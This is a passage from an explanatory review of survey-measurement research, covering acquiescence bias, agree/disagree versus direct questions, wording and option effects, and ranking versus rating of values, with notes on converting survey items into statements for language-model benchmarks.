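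The problem is worse for scales with many items. If ten statements measured unrelated opinions but all correlated at 0.21 in this way, they would have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.72, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a coherent scale. These calculations use averages over 14 countries and rely on the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the size of the risk but don't estimate it for any other questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) warns more generally that when researchers use agree/disagree scales, the relationships they estimate between constructs are sensitive to the choice of scale and statistical model.

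### Studies that found little or no difference

Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, compared agree/disagree statements with direct questions in two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study. The items measured political efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can understand and influence politics. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the respondents most prone to acquiescence (agreeing with statements regardless of their content), whose answers direct questions should improve most. Lelkes and Weiss leave open whether agree/disagree statements do no harm or direct questions fail to fix the harm they do.

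The validity they measured was *concurrent validity*, which is how well the answers correlate with something else the construct should be related to. This differs from validity in the multitrait-multimethod model, but a large gap in quality should still affect it. If a construct correlates at 0.40 with some perfectly measured behaviour, a single item with a quality of 0.75, like the direct questions about doctors, would correlate with that behaviour at 0.35, and one with a quality of 0.40 would correlate at 0.25. A study needs well over a thousand people per format to detect such a difference reliably. Concurrent validity can also mislead if the answers are compared with a question that uses the same format as one of the versions, because the two then share a method effect.

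*Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019), a much smaller study, randomly gave 64 people in Wisconsin an 11-item trust scale written as either statements or direct questions, then asked them how they arrived at their answers. Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 for the statements and 0.60 for the direct questions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Neither version was clearly better at predicting whether people had taken part in medical research or would be willing to. But with 32 people per version, the study could have missed even a large difference in validity.

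Dykema and colleagues suggest that acquiescence and the repeated answer options may have made the statements look more reliable than they were. The repeated options could well have had this effect, but acquiescence is a less likely cause. Agreement meant trust on about half of the items and distrust on the rest, so the answers of someone who agreed with everything would largely cancel out.

In the interviews, some people took the direct questions as tests of knowledge. One woman, asked how often researchers have the best interests of her ethnic group in mind, replied that she had no way of knowing. People who got the statements could choose "neither agree nor disagree" in such cases, which kept the interview going but gave a middling trust score to people who had no opinion. The direct questions had no such option, and people left 10% of them unanswered, compared with 3% of the statements.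 One participant answered "never" when asked how often researchers treat people like guinea pigs, then explained that he or she didn't know.

The direct questions also had options that changed from item to item, and interviewers read them aloud without showing a card. Some people forgot the options, and one forgot the question by the time the interviewer had repeated them. On the items where the last option meant the most trust, people chose it 32% of the time, compared with 4% for "strongly disagree", the last option in the statement version. Dykema and colleagues had predicted this pattern, since people who can't keep a list in mind tend to pick the last option. Saris and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because their interviewers showed cards with the options. A language model gets the options in writing, so it may not have this problem with direct questions.

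The formats can also confuse people without the recorded answers showing it. In response to a direct question, one participant said that researchers care "a great deal" more about their research than about the people in it. When the interviewer asked why, she explained that researchers need their participants and so must care about them just as much. After hearing the question again, she changed her answer to "not at all". Removing the agreement scale therefore doesn't help if the comparison in the question is hard to follow.

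For *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, Wessman (2023) asked 4,444 members of an online panel in Sweden about ten political proposals in one of three formats: agree/disagree, a rating from "very good" to "very bad" proposal, or a direct question. For six of the proposals, she tested how strongly the answers were linked to a fact or opinion that should go with them, such as political orientation for shrinking the public sector. In four of the six tests, the link was weaker with the agree/disagree answers than with the direct ones, but only two of these differences were statistically significant. Wessman concludes that direct questions may give slightly better data. She notes that they appeared one per page while the other two formats appeared in grids, so the layout could account for some of the difference.

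Experiments comparing the two formats favour direct questions overall, but the evidence is not conclusive. In their 2021 review, Dykema and colleagues identified 20 experiments, not all of which measured the same things. Three found higher validity for direct questions, six found no consistent difference and none found higher validity for statements. For reliability, five favoured direct questions, two favoured statements and two found no difference. These counts weight every experiment equally, whether it involved 64 people in Wisconsin or surveys in 23 countries.

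However, much of the evidence for direct questions comes from a small group of researchers. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites five works for the higher quality of item-specific scales. Four of them have Saris, Revilla or Krosnick as an author, and all three worked on the European experiments. Kuru and Pasek provide independent support. In their study of questions about Facebook use, the estimated reliability and validity of the statements fell once they controlled for the effect of the format, while those of the direct questions didn't.

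### When the two formats come close

Some statements are closer to direct questions than others. In the work experiment, respondents rated how true a statement was rather than how much they agreed with it, and validity was nearly perfect. Someone whose job is quite secure hardly has to translate that into an answer of "quite true" to "My job is secure". The value statements in IndieValueCatalog, such as "I feel quite secure these days", work similarly only when a reader sees all four sentences for Q131 and can treat them as the options of a direct question. Anyone asked to agree or disagree with just one of them would face the same problem as the always-happy person.

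Asking for agreement may even suit some values. Dykema and colleagues suggest this for statements with "should", such as that adult children should take care of their ageing parents. Researchers use these statements to learn whether people accept a rule, and agreeing is a natural way to accept one. Many items in value questionnaires state rules, including the World Values Survey item that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. But someone who rejects that rule may think men and women have an equal right, or that women have a greater one. A direct question offering all three positions would distinguish these views.

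Two formats can also relate to other opinions in similar ways but produce different averages, as Wessman's did. On an index from 0 for the least favourable answer to 1 for the most favourable, the direct questions averaged 0.53 and the agree/disagree items averaged 0.38. The answer options help to explain the gap. Four of the five agree/disagree options expressed some degree of agreement, so a lukewarm supporter could choose "agree a little" and score 0.25. The direct question about the public sector, by contrast, had two options for growth, two for cuts and a neutral one between them. Similarly, if a researcher turned Q131 into "I feel secure these days", the people who agreed most might well be those who had felt most secure on the original question. But the researcher still couldn't treat the share who agreed as equivalent to the 65% of Americans who said they felt very or quite secure.

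## How often do people agree whatever the statement says?

Some people agree with almost any statement. Saris and colleagues report that more than a hundred studies have found this tendency, called acquiescence. The usual test is a split-ballot experiment, in which one random group responds to a statement, such as "I feel secure these days", and another responds to its opposite, "I don't feel secure these days". The share agreeing with the first statement is usually larger than the share disagreeing with the second. The two shares would be equal if only the content mattered. Jon Krosnick, who worked on the European format experiments, has put the typical effect at around 10%.

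Acquiescence creates the gap by raising agreement with one statement and lowering disagreement with the other. If it is equally strong in both groups, a gap of 10 percentage points means each version is off by 5 points.

### Politeness, deference and low effort

Some people may agree out of politeness, to avoid the friction of disagreeing. This would make acquiescence a personal trait, and research summarised by Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, suggests that the tendency is fairly stable across topics and over months. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that acquiescence on agreement scales was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. Among individuals, it was strongest in people who saw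 themselves as similar to others. Politeness may therefore work more as a social norm than as a personal trait.

Respondents may also agree out of deference. They may take a statement as a sign of what the researcher believes and go along with it, especially if the researcher seems to have higher status. Saris and colleagues cite support for this from studies published between 1960 and 1971, and the link with openness to influence is consistent with it. But acquiescence also occurs in online surveys, where there is no interviewer and respondents could defer only to the unseen person who wrote the questions.

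The remaining explanation is low effort. Krosnick argues that people who take shortcuts tend to look for reasons a statement might be true and neglect reasons it might be false. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a related theory, in which people automatically accept a statement as they take it in and need a further step to reject it. Someone who is tired or bored skips that step and agrees with both a statement and its opposite.

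These explanations often predict the same behaviour. If people with little schooling agree more, they could be deferring to an educated interviewer or finding the questions hard work. *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding* (2019) attributes acquiescence to a combination of influences, including a respondent's age and education.

### Inflated estimates of conspiracy beliefs

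Acquiescence matters most when few people hold a belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people believe a rumour and 10% of the others agree with whatever they read. Then 14.5% of people will agree with the rumour, and about two thirds of them won't believe it. If 60% believed it, only about 6% of those agreeing wouldn't believe it.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) tested how much this affects published estimates. They ran six surveys in the United States and China between 2016 and 2021, with 53 questions on rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. Each question had an original and a reversed version, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Respondents got one version of each question at random. Hill and Roberts counted people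 as holding the belief if they agreed with the original or rejected the reversal, and counted "don't know" as not holding it.

The original version gave the higher estimate for 52 of the 53 questions. The table shows four results from a survey of 2,055 Americans in December 2020.

| Original statement, shortened | Agreed with the original | Rejected the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about newly found Clinton emails | 64% | 22% |
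| Trump refused to say in a debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The statements about the FBI director and the debate are true, so acquiescence can make the public look well informed as well as gullible. The gap was even larger, at 43 points, when Chinese respondents judged whether Barack Obama was born in the United States, which many of them had probably never thought about. Americans' answers were nearly the same in both versions when the question was whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon.

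Acquiescence also distorted the links between beliefs and politics. People are more likely to believe false news stories that suit their side, but this link was 45% weaker for the most widely reported stories when the survey used reversed statements. Hill and Roberts also tested whether very conservative people were more likely to believe each of a set of rumours. For half the questions, the answer depended on which version of the statement they used.

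Paying people for correct answers to factual questions didn't remove the bias, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help someone who doesn't know. The quality of the sample mattered more. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* (2026) repeated part of the study on the original online platform and on a panel with more careful respondents. The average gap between the versions was about 15 points in the original data, 12 in the repeat on the same platform, and 5 on the better panel. On the better panel, the effect was strongest when the survey offered a "not sure" option, even though such an option might be expected to help people who have no opinion.

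### Differences by education and country

Acquiescence does more harm to comparisons when some groups are more prone to it than others. *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and colleagues, showed that less educated Americans agreed more often whatever the statement said. This explained why earlier researchers, who used statements for which agreement always counted as authoritarian, had found them more authoritarian.

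Hill and Roberts at first found the same link between low education and acquiescence, but a coding error had produced it. The survey company had entered the education of 14 people as −3105, and the analysis treated this as a real value. After removing the error, Hill and Roberts (2025) reported the opposite, that more educated people acquiesced more. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* traced this result to careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their postgraduate degrees. The better panel showed no link between education and acquiescence.

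Other evidence still suggests that education plays some part. Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak (2017), in *Acquiescence response styles*, studied almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and found that education and conservatism partly explained differences in acquiescence within countries. Differences between countries in corruption and collectivism (roughly, how much group membership matters to people) explained a further 15% of the variation.

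National differences in acquiescence also recur from one survey to another. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of seven surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. National estimates from different surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, although the surveys used different questions and samples. A country that seems to endorse several unrelated values may therefore just have many people who agree readily.

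Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016), in *Clusters of cultures*, show how this can affect research on values. They analysed 15 agree/disagree items on family and gender roles from the European Values Study, answered by 64,602 people in 47 countries. Some statements were egalitarian, such as that men should take as much responsibility as women for the home and children, and others were traditional, such as that most women really want a home and children. People who agree with one kind should tend to reject the other. But in a group of 31 mostly Eastern European countries, across all eight gender items, people who agreed with the egalitarian statements also tended to agree with the traditional ones.

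Van Vlimmeren and colleagues then added acquiescence to their statistical model as a tendency that affects every item equally and is unrelated to a person's views. With this adjustment, people who agreed with the traditional gender items were slightly less likely to agree with the egalitarian ones. The adjustment also changed country rankings, but only in the East and mainly among formerly communist countries, while rankings within Western Europe hardly changed.

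Smith and colleagues point out that the World Values Survey makes no such adjustment. Acquiescence also affects Schwartz's portraits, but in different cultures. When people compared themselves with portraits, acquiescence was highest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency. Turning portraits into agree/disagree statements could therefore change which countries appear to care most about a value, even if the content stayed the same.

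### How much of it is really content?

There is good reason to doubt that every excess of agreement is acquiescence, because some of the reversed statements in Hill and Roberts's experiments aren't true opposites. Someone could agree with both "should accept the outcome" and its reversal, "need not accept the outcome", if they think a losing candidate ought to concede but has no duty to. In the reversed FBI statement, the director also "kept to himself", which isn't in the original.

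Imperfect opposites can hide acquiescence as well. The original statement was that American officials had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the reversal was that officials had tried to prevent them. A person who thinks officials did neither would reject both statements. The gap for this question was 12.5 points in the unexpected direction.

Hill and Roberts checked how much ambiguity mattered by separating out 35 questions whose two versions were clear logical opposites. The average bias was 8.9 points for these questions and 7.3 for the rest, so ambiguity can't explain the overall result.

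The way people understand the statements is still a good explanation for some of the answers about values. Someone in Bulgaria might agree both that most women really want a home and children and that a job is the best way for a woman to be independent, since women may want one thing and need another. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues still found differences between parts of Europe after adjusting for acquiescence, and they conclude that some of the items have different meanings in different places.

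Another objection is that agreeableness may be part of a culture's values, so removing it could also remove some of what researchers want to know. Smith and colleagues think this depends on what a study measures. The objection is reasonable for a study of harmony but much weaker for a study of gender roles, where agreeing with everything is little evidence of whether someone thinks mothers should work.

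Researchers also disagree about how large the problem is. Experiments on attitudes to immigrants that estimated several kinds of error together consistently found that random error was the largest. Findings about who acquiesces are also inconsistent, partly because researchers measure acquiescence in different ways, as Plieninger and Heck note. The randomised experiments with clear opposites are strong evidence that acquiescence exists, but a figure such as 10% can't be used to predict how much of it will occur in a particular questionnaire.

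### Separating the trait from the bias

Researchers can estimate acquiescence if a questionnaire is *balanced*, with as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. Agreement counts towards the construct on forward-keyed items and against it on reverse-keyed items. Acquiescence increases agreement with both kinds of item, while the trait (a person's real position on the construct) moves agreement with them in opposite directions.

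Let t be the trait and b the bias, both in scale points, and let m be the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means "strongly agree", m is 3. Without bias, someone with a trait of t would average t on the forward-keyed items and 2m − t on the reverse-keyed ones. Adding the bias to both gives the observed averages, F and R:

F = t + b

R = 2m − t + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

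t = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a group averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Then

t = 3 + (4.2 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.4

b = (4.2 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = 0.8

The group leans slightly towards the value, but the forward-keyed items alone would have given 4.2, a strong endorsement. The trait score equals the reverse-keyed average here only by coincidence. Researchers usually get the same result by flipping the reverse-keyed answers, so that 3.4 becomes 2.6, and averaging that with 4.2.

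Hill and Roberts use the same principle when each person sees only one version of a question. For the FBI statement, averaging 64% and 22% gives an estimate of 43% who hold the belief, with a bias of 21 points in each direction. This corrects the group figure but doesn't identify which people acquiesced.

With forward-keyed items alone, a researcher has only the first equation, F = t + b. An average of 4.2 could mean a trait of 4.2 with no bias, a trait of 3.4 with a bias of 0.8, or anything in between. Fifty more forward-keyed items would measure the sum more precisely but wouldn't separate t from b. Correlations between the items don't help either. As van Vlimmeren and colleagues explain, researchers can't distinguish people who acquiesce from people who hold the value using these answers, since both groups agree with all the items.

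This bias also affects comparisons. If two countries had the same trait level of 3.4, but one had a bias of 0.8 and the other 0.2, their forward-keyed averages would be 4.2 and 3.6, and the first would seem to hold the value much more strongly. Correcting for the bias would require other information, such as the same people's answers to a wide range of unrelated statements. Subtracting a person's average over all of Schwartz's portraits works in a similar way, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care about values overall.

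### Problems with reversed items

The calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this improbable, especially since reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. If the bias were 0.8 on forward-keyed items but 0.4 on reverse-keyed ones, the estimated trait would be too high by half the difference, or 0.2. The equations also fail near the ends of the scale. Someone with a trait of 4.8 can't have a bias of 0.8, because no answer is higher than 5.

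Respondents also sometimes misread negations. Suppose a man who feels completely secure strongly agrees with "I feel secure these days" and then, overlooking the "not", strongly agrees with "I do not feel secure these days". Both answers are 5, so the formulas give him a trait of 3 and a bias of 2. He would wrongly appear to have no clear feeling and a strong tendency to agree. Replacing the negation with "I feel unsafe these days" makes the statement easier to read but changes its meaning, since someone who does not feel secure may not feel unsafe either.

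Reversed items don't always perform worse than forward-keyed ones, though the "rarely" statements about doctors did. Primi and colleagues (2019), in *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence*, found the reverse-keyed items more valid in a questionnaire on social and emotional skills given to 12,987 Brazilian pupils. Each of its 18 scales had three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items. How well a reversal works probably depends a good deal on how naturally one can word the opposite.

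Statistical models can estimate acquiescence in a balanced questionnaire, but they may not produce accurate scores for individuals. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* evaluates a common model, which gives each person a constant shift across all items, and concludes that it does not help recover individuals' uncontaminated scores. Ignoring acquiescence can also cause errors. In 160 tests on constructs such as populism and sexism, *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* found that acquiescence could severely distort the relationship between two constructs and even reverse its direction.

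A questionnaire can also present a statement and its opposite together and ask which is closer to the truth. The American National Election Studies did this in 2020 for questions about misinformation. Hill and Roberts describe it as an improvement on asking for agreement, as does *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*. Respondents then have no single statement to agree with, but the researcher still has to write two sentences that differ only in the intended way.

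## Can a seemingly neutral change of wording or options change the answer?

Direct questions mostly avoid acquiescence because they don't give respondents a statement to agree with. But answers to direct questions can still shift when a researcher replaces a word with its apparent opposite, mentions a second point of view or adds an option. Survey researchers have tested such changes with split-ballot experiments since 1940, and some of the effects are larger than the 10% that Krosnick gives as typical for acquiescence.

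Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain a limit of these experiments in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Researchers can check a reported rent against a receipt, but they have no such record for an opinion. If two random groups given different wordings answer differently, the wording matters, but the experiment usually can't show which version is better. Experienced analysts therefore distrust the percentages and compare groups instead, hoping that the effect of the wording cancels out. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of these experiments in the 1970s, named this assumption *form-resistant correlation*. If it held everywhere, a rewritten questionnaire could produce wrong percentages for every question and still show correctly which groups are more religious than others.

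### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1940, the American pollster Elmo Roper asked one group whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should allow them. In the first group, 54% would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second would not allow them, according to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, which takes the figures from Donald Rugg's 1941 report of the experiment. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the two figures should have been about equal.

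Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) reports that nearly 80% now opposed forbidding the speeches, but only about 55% favoured allowing them. Opposition to the speeches had fallen by 30 points or more since 1940 with either verb. But a researcher who compared the 1940 answers about forbidding with the 1976 answers about allowing would have found a drop from 54% to about 45%, and missed most of the change.

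Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, looked instead at indifferent people, who want neither to ban the speeches nor to endorse them and so say no to both questions. Their four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. In 1940, 54% of Americans wanted to forbid the speeches and 25% wanted to allow them. If the explanation is right, the remaining 21% were indifferent, which accounts for the gap between the 54% who would forbid the speeches and the 75% who would not allow them.

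Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether "forbid" and "allow" bring different attitudes to mind or only change how people turn the same attitude into an answer. Her evidence favours the second explanation. People seem to need a stronger opinion before they say yes to "forbid", perhaps because a ban is an extreme position they might have to defend. On this view, the two questions divide the same range of opinion at different points, and either one can show which of two groups is more tolerant.

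A fixed correction still wouldn't make the percentages match. If attitudes to the speeches followed a normal distribution, the 1940 figures would put the two cut-off points about 0.57 standard deviations apart. In 1940, when opinion was divided, 21% of people fell between them. If 95% of people had wanted a ban, only about 4% would have fallen between points the same distance apart. Holleman reviewed the research since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), and found that the effect was large on average and held across questions and experiments, but varied enormously in size. The variation was partly related to the complexity of the issue in combination with features of the question's text.

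The choice between "forbid" and "allow" can also affect how much people change their minds when they read arguments about an issue. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public parks. Those who considered whether to forbid these things moved further from their original positions than those who considered whether to allow them. So people who start with the same attitude may end up with different attitudes depending on the verb.

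Replacing a word or phrase with an apparent synonym does not always change the answers. Schuman and Presser found no difference between "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy". Other pairs produce very different answers, but often because one version adds a meaning that the other lacks. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, found that 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45% supported "amnesty". "Amnesty" suggests forgiving an offence, while "path to citizenship" suggests that people have to do something to qualify. In a 2005 Pew Research Center poll, described in *Writing Survey Questions* (2021), 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives, and 44% favoured letting doctors assist them in committing suicide. The medical act is much the same, but "suicide" has moral and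 religious associations that "end their lives" mostly lacks.

Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that such a change of tone could alter the apparent relationship between an opinion and education, as well as the percentage giving each answer. Combining several items into an index, the usual remedy for one badly worded item, didn't adequately solve the problem. The assumption that correlations stay the same when the wording changes, known as form-resistant correlation, therefore needs to be tested for each questionnaire, even if it seems to hold for "forbid" and "allow".

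### Naming one side or both

A researcher can ask "Do you favour X?", "Do you favour or oppose X?" or "Do you favour X or Y?" Kalton and Schuman report that adding "or oppose" generally makes little difference, presumably because people already know they can say no, but adding a real alternative, Y, often makes a large difference. They note that the alternative may bring in a new issue, so people are no longer making the same choice.

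The alternative a question offers can also change the answer. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and only 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Neither result shows how important domestic policy was to people in absolute terms. Similarly, Q150 in the World Values Survey, which asks people to choose between freedom and security, doesn't show how important either is to them in absolute terms. A person who picks freedom over security might not pick it over equality, so a rewritten version has to keep both options to measure the same preference.

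Pew also compared the two approaches on one of its regular questions about values. In one version, people agreed or disagreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. In the other, they chose between military strength and diplomacy. Pew describes the overall results as very different, and the pattern of answers by education level also tended to differ a lot. Some of this is probably acquiescence, since only one version had a statement to agree with. But a person could also sincerely agree with the statement about military strength and still prefer diplomacy when it is offered as an option. The single statement measures whether people find a claim acceptable, while the choice measures which of two claims they find more convincing.

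Naming a possible harm instead of an opponent can also change the answer. In January 2003, 68% of Americans in a Pew poll favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if" American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% favoured it. That addition is clearly not neutral, but the scenarios researchers build from survey topics contain many such details.

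### Lists, "don't know" and the middle

People tend to choose from the options they see, even when they would have said something else unprompted. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment by Schuman and Presser on what people most want in a job. One group chose from five options on a card, and 59% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other group answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of their answers fitted none of the five options, and 21% fell into the category "stimulating work", the nearest match to accomplishment. Chances for advancement were chosen by 17% of the first group but mentioned by 2% of the second.

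The share choosing job security was nearly the same in both formats, at about 7%. But in two further experiments with a better list of options, people with more education were clearly less likely to choose security from the list, while the free answers showed no such relationship. A researcher's conclusion about education and security could therefore depend on the format. Schuman and Presser also found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than free answers do, perhaps because everyone considers the same possibilities.

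Leaving out a "don't know" option can lead people to invent an opinion. Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, and about 30% gave an opinion. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, 10% or fewer did. On a more familiar subject, whether local courts treat criminals too harshly, 7% volunteered that they didn't know, but 29% said they didn't have enough information when the question offered that answer, as Effortmark reports. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance of views was usually about the same in both versions. The correlations between different opinions sometimes changed, but in no consistent direction.

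Middle options attract even more people. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, offering one raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series and 15 to 49 in another. Presser and Schuman found that the extra neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so the ratio of supporters to opponents stayed the same. That ratio changed in two of three comparable experiments by Kalton and colleagues. A researcher who drops the middle option therefore can't assume that people who would have chosen it will divide the same way as everyone else.

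The label of the middle option also matters. Older experiments used definite positions, such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now". The common label "neither agree nor disagree" is also true of someone who has never thought about the issue. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, interviewers in Britain asked people about one of three unfamiliar topics, then asked everyone who chose the middle option why they chose it. The share of them who said they had an opinion in the middle was only 16% for the European Commission, 13% for nanotechnology and 25% for genetically modified food. Most of the others had no opinion.

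For the European Commission, 30% of the sample had chosen "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", but only about 5% of the sample had a view that they placed in the middle. With the hidden "don't knows" included, men and people interested in politics were significantly more positive about the Commission. These differences were no longer significant once the "don't knows" were removed, although the smaller sample accounts for part of the change. Surprisingly, people interested in the subject were more likely to hide their lack of an opinion, perhaps because they felt they ought to have one. Adding "don't know" to the printed card didn't make the middle option any less popular.

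These topics were deliberately obscure, so the figures don't apply to questions about family or religion, where most people have a view. Leaving out the middle option also causes errors, because neutral people then have to pick a side. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, by O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, analysed agree/disagree items on science and technology from a 1992 European survey. The versions with a middle option contained less random error, and their validity was no different. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) also found, in six telephone surveys, that forcing people to take a side lowered data quality for some types of question.

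### Ranking values and rating them

Researchers can ask people to rate how important each value is or to rank the values against each other. For decades, sociologists used ranking to study what parents want for their children. The American sociologist Melvin Kohn gave parents a list of 13 qualities, including honesty, obedience, good manners and an interest in how and why things happen. Parents chose the three most desirable, then the best of those three, and did the same for the least important. The top quality scored 5, the next two 4, the seven unmentioned ones 3, the next two 2 and the bottom one 1. Every parent's scores therefore add up to 39, so no parent can score every quality highly.

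In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) compared rankings and ratings of parents' values in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Some respondents got Kohn's ranking task, and others rated the same 13 qualities one at a time, from "extremely important" to "not at all important". The two methods produced a similar order of qualities for the sample as a whole, but the relationships between the qualities differed. Kohn's rankings had shown a contrast between parents who valued self-direction and parents who valued conformity. Parents who give one quality more weight in a ranking have to give another less, but in ratings they can give both the top score.

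Some of the difference is purely arithmetical. Suppose people rank *k* goals, the ranks of each goal have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two goals is *r*. Because each person's ranks add up to the same total, that total has no variance:

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0

r = −1 / (k − 1)

When people rank four goals, the average correlation between the goals must be −0.33 even if nobody sees any conflict between them, so ranking can make compatible values look opposed. With 13 goals, the average is only −0.08. If people rate the goals instead, and some call everything important while others are more sparing, all the ratings will tend to correlate positively, which can make opposed values look compatible.

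Earlier research, summarised in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, didn't settle whether ranking or rating is better. Rankings were slightly more stable when people repeated the task, while ratings predicted other things about them somewhat better. Ranking also takes about three times as long and more concentration. The two methods agreed less well for individuals than for whole samples, mainly because ratings allow ties.

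The main dispute is whether those ties are real. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, proposed that many people rate everything highly to avoid a hard choice. When they removed respondents who rated the qualities nearly the same, the rating results looked more like the ranking results. They concluded that ranking may be the better method. But someone who considers honesty and responsibility equally important would also rate them the same, and removing such people is bound to make the remaining sample's ratings look more like rankings. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings are more valid than rankings.

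Whether ratings or rankings are better probably depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know whether people would give up some free speech for public order, respondents have to choose between the two at some point. If the claim is that one country cares more about both than another does, rankings can't support it, because they show only the order of people's priorities, not how much people care about each. Subtracting each person's average rating from their individual ratings, as GESIS recommends for Schwartz's portraits, makes ratings relative too, but people can still avoid a choice by rating every portrait the same.

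The postmaterialist index in the World Values Survey relies on such choices. In one list, respondents choose the most important and second most important of four national goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Those who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose more say and free speech count as postmaterialists, and the rest count as mixed. If a researcher rewrote the goals as four statements, such as "Protecting free speech is important", many people would agree with all four, and the index could not classify them.

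Adding "most" preserves the choice if the respondent can pick only one statement. Each of these questions in IndieValueCatalog has four statements, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 30% right after reading 200 statements that matched the person's other answers, and 35% right after reading none. On most other topics, reading the statements made it much more accurate. Perhaps statements about what a person values reveal little about what they would put first, or the index itself may be noisy.

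The survey's list of qualities that children should learn at home involves a milder trade-off, because respondents can choose at most five of the 11. A mother who thinks highly of obedience may leave it out because she has used up her five choices. If a benchmark then represents her answer as "Obedience is not an important quality in a child", it attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold.

### What merged answers lose

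Polar statements record little more than which side a person took, so they merge answers that the original scale kept apart. Suppose a 10-point scale runs from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and everyone who answers 6 or higher is assigned the statement "I agree". Someone who answered 6 then gets the same statement as someone who answered 10. Five invented populations illustrate the effect.

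| Population | Average on the scale | Share who get "I agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Everyone at 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Everyone at 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Half at 5, half at 6 | 5.5 | 50% |
| Half at 1, half at 10 | 5.5 | 50% |

The merged data treat a move from 5 to 6 as a complete change of answer but don't register a move from 6 to 10 at all. The last two populations look the same in the merged data, even though people in one nearly agree with each other and people in the other hold opposite views.

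Real responses also tend to cluster around the cut, because a 10-point scale has no middle. Züll and Scholz (2016), in *10 points versus 11 points*, randomly gave members of online panels in six countries a political left-right scale with 10 or 11 points. The shares on each side below are sums of their published percentages. The remaining respondents didn't place themselves.

| Country and scale | Left half | Midpoint | Right half |
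|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 11 points | 23% | 35% | 29% |
| Canada, 10 points | 52% | none | 38% |
| United States, 11 points | 22% | 38% | 34% |
| United States, 10 points | 38% | none | 55% |

More Canadians placed themselves on the right than on the left on the 11-point scale, but the left had a clear lead on the 10-point scale, which has no midpoint. Many Canadians who wanted the middle apparently chose the fifth point, while Americans more often chose the sixth. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but nearly half of the Americans on the "right" of the 10-point scale were on the point next to the centre. A polar statement would describe them in the same words as committed conservatives.

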